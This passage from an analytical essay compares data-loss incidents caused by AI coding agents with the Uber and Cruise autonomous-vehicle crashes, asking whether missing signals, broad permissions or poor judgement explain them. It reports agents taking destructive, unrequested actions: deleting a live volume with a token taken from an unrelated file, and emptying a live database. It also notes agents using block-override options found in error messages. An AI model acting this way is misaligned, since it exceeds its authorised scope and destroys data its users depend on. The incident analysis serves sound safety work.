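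The mirror contained 614 junctions, the Windows form of the folder links in the earlier storage example. The new script followed the junctions and deleted the files they pointed to, instead of deleting the junctions themselves. It logged 55,550 deletions in 103 seconds. Only 7,332 of the deleted files were in the old mirror, and the developer attributes the rest to the live project. Those included much of the local history kept by Git, a version-control program, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere.

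The decisive action was starting the script. The agent did not tell the developer that it had broken something until the script had finished, so a warning during the deletion would probably have come too late.

The agent had been told to leave the originals alone, but to follow that instruction it also needed to know that the junctions led to live files. Windows's ordinary `dir` command labels junctions, so the agent could have found them with one command. It may already have had the information in its context, if the old script had created the junctions and the agent had read that script. Antipov does not report whether this happened.

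An ordinary preview might not have helped. A program that follows a junction usually records each file under the junction's path, so a list of the files to delete would have shown 55,550 paths that seemed to be inside the mirror. The total would have been a clue, since it was more than seven times the number of files actually in the mirror. A preview that showed where each path led would have revealed the mistake directly. Better still, a delete command that removes junctions without entering them would have made the preview unnecessary.

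The failure has rival explanations. Commenters mostly blamed the developer for having no remote backup, as SC Media UK also reported. A backup would have greatly reduced the loss, but the agent would still have deleted the files. Antipov points to the lack of a sandbox, since Claude Code's sandbox does not work on Windows without an added Linux layer. A sandbox would have stopped this script only if it checked where each path led, because the paths themselves looked permitted.

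### The PocketOS database and its backups

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage their bookings. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described how a coding agent deleted the company's live database in April 2026. Railway, the company that hosted the database, replied in a post by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both posts print the same deletion command, so there is little doubt about what the agent did:

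1. The agent, a coding tool called Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy used for testing. It ran into a mismatch in login credentials.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, a unit of storage at Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains.
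4. It sent Railway a single command with the volume's identifier. Railway's system carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the live database, and the recent backups disappeared with it.

PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup while its customers rebuilt their bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). A trade-press report in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) dates the incident to Friday, 25 April, but that day was a Saturday, and Crane's post implies the 24th.

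The deciding fact was that the identifier belonged to a volume with live data. The agent could not tell this from the identifier, which is a string of letters and numbers, or from the command, which did not name an environment. It could probably have looked it up. In August, Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* listed a query that returns the details of a volume in a specific environment. If the query already existed in April, one call would have been enough to find out.

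The diagnosis depends on where the agent got the identifier, which neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains. If it came from a listing that named the live environment, the agent disregarded a fact in its context. If it came from a settings file in the test copy, the live volume may have looked like a test volume until the agent checked.

Crane asked the agent for its reasons. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not verified this or read Railway's documentation, and had violated every principle it was given. Many reports treated this as a confession, but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised caution because some details came from the chatbot itself. It is plausible that the agent made this guess, but the model could also have constructed the explanation afterwards from the outcome.

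The reply also overstates the case against the agent. One rule it quotes prohibits "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requests them. Deleting a volume is not a Git command, so the wording does not cover it, though the rule's purpose plainly extends to databases. The other rule, never to guess, does apply if the agent did guess. Even without these rules, the agent had good reasons to stop, because nobody had requested a deletion and the token came from a file unrelated to the job. Poor judgement therefore explains more here than in the September case.

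Crane wrote that every Railway token gives full access. Abdelwahab replied that tokens can be limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, and that this one had the widest scope because the set-up process did not make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging would have blocked the deletion. However, web domains usually belong to the live site, so a token for domain work would usually need access to the live environment. Because these limits don't restrict what a token can do within an environment, that token might still have been able to delete the live volume. Crane's complaint that nobody could restrict a token to domain work is therefore still largely unanswered, though Abdelwahab describes detailed permissions for a separate kind of login for outside apps.

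Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the backups. Crane objected that Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, and Railway's documentation included the warning "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Abdelwahab says that the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups in another location. Both accounts imply that the customer could not restore the recent data without Railway's help.

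Deleting a Railway volume from the web dashboard could be reversed for 48 hours, but deleting it through the programming interface took effect immediately. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume deleted on 13 April, a Railway employee explained this difference to another customer and quoted a warning from the documentation. A person or an agent that had read only about the dashboard could easily have expected a grace period.

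After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to its API. This made the action milder without giving the agent a new signal, and it would have saved the data even if the agent had made the same mistake. A required environment argument, like the expected owner in the redesigned delete tool, could also have caught the mistake, because the server would have refused a call that gave "staging".

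### A live database in the wrong field

In July 2026 a developer was reworking the comparison pages of a personal website with Claude Opus 5. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports, citing the developer's Reddit post, that the agent had a direct connection to the live database and permission to run commands and fix problems in it.

The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing the structure of databases. Prisma can work out a database's structure by replaying its recorded changes in a disposable *shadow database*, which it empties first. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff` and gave the live database's address as the shadow database's. Prisma emptied the live database and began to rebuild it from an outdated set of changes. The reset affected all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and nearly 130 descriptions of software tools. Two tables disappeared entirely because the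 outdated set did not include them. The developer could recover most of the data from backups and other sources.

The agent may well have had the information that the database was live, although the headline of Antipov's article presents the failure as confusion between a live database and a test one. The developer had connected the agent to the live database to repair it. The command's effect was much less obvious, because "diff" suggests a comparison that changes nothing. In that case, the deciding fact was that Prisma would empty the database named in that field, and a label reading "live" would not have been enough to prevent the failure.

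Prisma's documentation contained the relevant fact, and the model may also have learned it in training, but the tool did not supply it when the agent needed it. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), a post from Prisma's maker, confirms that the tool empties the shadow database at the start of every run without asking. The agent discovered the loss a few minutes later.

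Madden argues that tools, not agents, are at fault for such losses. Antipov puts more weight on access, because the agent could run dangerous commands on the live system without isolation, a limited role or human approval. Madden's post promotes a new version of Prisma, but its central change does fix this failure. The new version compares two recorded descriptions of the database without connecting to a live or disposable one, so there is no field where the wrong address could go. An older version could have been designed to refuse any shadow database that already contained rows.

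Madden also explains why a warning might not have worked. When some tools block a destructive command, their error message includes the option that overrides the block, and an agent trying to finish its job uses it. In an earlier incident, a request about one field ended with 87 deleted tables because a settings file pointed to the live database. Prisma had already begun to refuse its most destructive commands from agents unless a person consented. Such a rule would have prevented the July loss only if it had covered `migrate diff`, which does no harm unless it is given the wrong address.

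### Uber in Tempe, 2018

Self-driving cars provide better records, because they store what their sensors detected and what their software did with it. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published its report in 2019. It reconstructs how the software classified her:

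| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| About 4 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
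| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict where it would go. It treated unknown objects as stationary and expected bicycles to travel along their lane. It also didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

The deciding fact was that Herzberg was moving steadily across the road towards the car's lane. The sensors had tracked her for more than four seconds, but the signal was lost in the prediction software, which kept discarding the history that showed this movement. A person walking into the lane and an object standing beside it could therefore look the same to the path-planning software.

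The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for the car to stop. The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second, so it was about 24 metres away. With hard braking of 7 m/s², it needed 20² / (2 × 7) ≈ 29 metres. Even if it had braked that hard at once, it would have hit her at about 8 metres per second, or 18 miles per hour. It hit her at 39 miles per hour because Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency action to avoid braking for false alarms. If the software had used her movement to predict the collision 2.5 seconds before impact, the car would have had about 50 metres to stop.

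Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history and removed the pause. In a simulation using the recorded data, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This is good evidence that the car had enough information to avoid the crash, although Uber ran the simulation itself and had made several changes at once.

The NTSB nevertheless found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. An attentive operator might have prevented the death, but the software would still have had the same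 fault.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and General Motors and published its report in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The analysis found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The taxi was designed to move out of traffic after a side impact, but it had hit someone in front and should have stayed where it was.

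The decisive action was the taxi's second movement, which was dangerous because a person lay under the car. A side camera had recorded her legs, but the software did not identify them as part of a person. The planning software therefore received the category "side impact", which could mean either a scraped door or a trapped pedestrian. The taxi stopped again only when one of its wheels behaved abnormally, and by then it had dragged her.

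Even without a clearer signal, the taxi could have stayed still and waited for a person to check. Blocking a lane for several minutes is a minor harm compared with driving over somebody, so even a small chance that a person was under the car would have justified the wait. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how their software responded to collisions.

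The public dispute was mostly about disclosure. California's motor vehicle department complained that Cruise had not told it about the second movement. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's staff had meant to let a video show the dragging and had not mentioned it aloud, and that poor internet connections had interfered with the video in some meetings. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash. An investigator who relied on the company's first description would have missed the decisive action.

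### Permissions, judgement or the operator?

Everyone who assigned blame in the language-model cases could point to something that would have helped. Crane blamed Railway more than the agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), while several readers of that article blamed PocketOS for letting an agent near its live systems. Both explanations can be true. If either a narrower token or a lookup would have saved the database, then lacking each one was a cause of the loss. Who should have provided the token or made the lookup is a separate question.

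Excessive permissions are the strongest rival explanation for the three language-model cases, since suitable limits could have prevented all of them. But some jobs require dangerous permissions. The developer in the July case wanted the agent to repair the live database, and an agent that can change a database's structure can usually destroy data as well. Signals help an agent avoid the harm that its permissions still allow.

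Weak judgement also contributed to all three, because a more careful agent would probably have checked first. Weak judgement explains the Uber crash less well. Once the software had discarded the pedestrian's movement history, better planning from the same inputs could have done little except slow the car for every unidentified object beside the road.

Operator error explains the size of some losses better than it explains what the agents did. Remote backups would have protected the developer in the September incident, but the agent would still have received the same information. The Uber case is different because the operator could have braked.

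| Case | Deciding fact | Status when the agent acted | Strongest rival explanation | Support for the missing-signal account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | The pedestrian was moving towards the car's lane | Detected, then discarded | Inattentive operator | Strong |
| Cruise, 2023 | A person was under the car | Partly visible to a camera but not recognised | A rule to move before anyone had checked | Fairly strong |
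| 48,000 files, September 2026 | The junctions led to live files | Obtainable with one command | An untested script with too much access | Moderate |
| Live database, July 2026 | Prisma empties the database named in that field | Obtainable from the documentation | Unrestricted access to live data | Moderate |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | The volume held live data | Probably obtainable with one query | Poor judgement and a broad token | Weak to moderate |

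The agent may have been able to get the deciding fact in each of the three language-model cases, so the strict aliasing argument does not settle any of them. These cases support the weaker claim that tools let an agent take a destructive step without first receiving the fact that should have stopped it. The two vehicle cases fit the argument better because the planning software could act only on what the perception software passed to it.

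The ratings for the language-model cases could change if the full transcripts became public. The PocketOS rating would rise if they showed that the agent took the identifier from a staging file that gave no sign of live data, and fall if they showed that a listing had labelled the volume as live. Investigators could also rebuild each situation with test data and run the signal-addition test described earlier on the same model.
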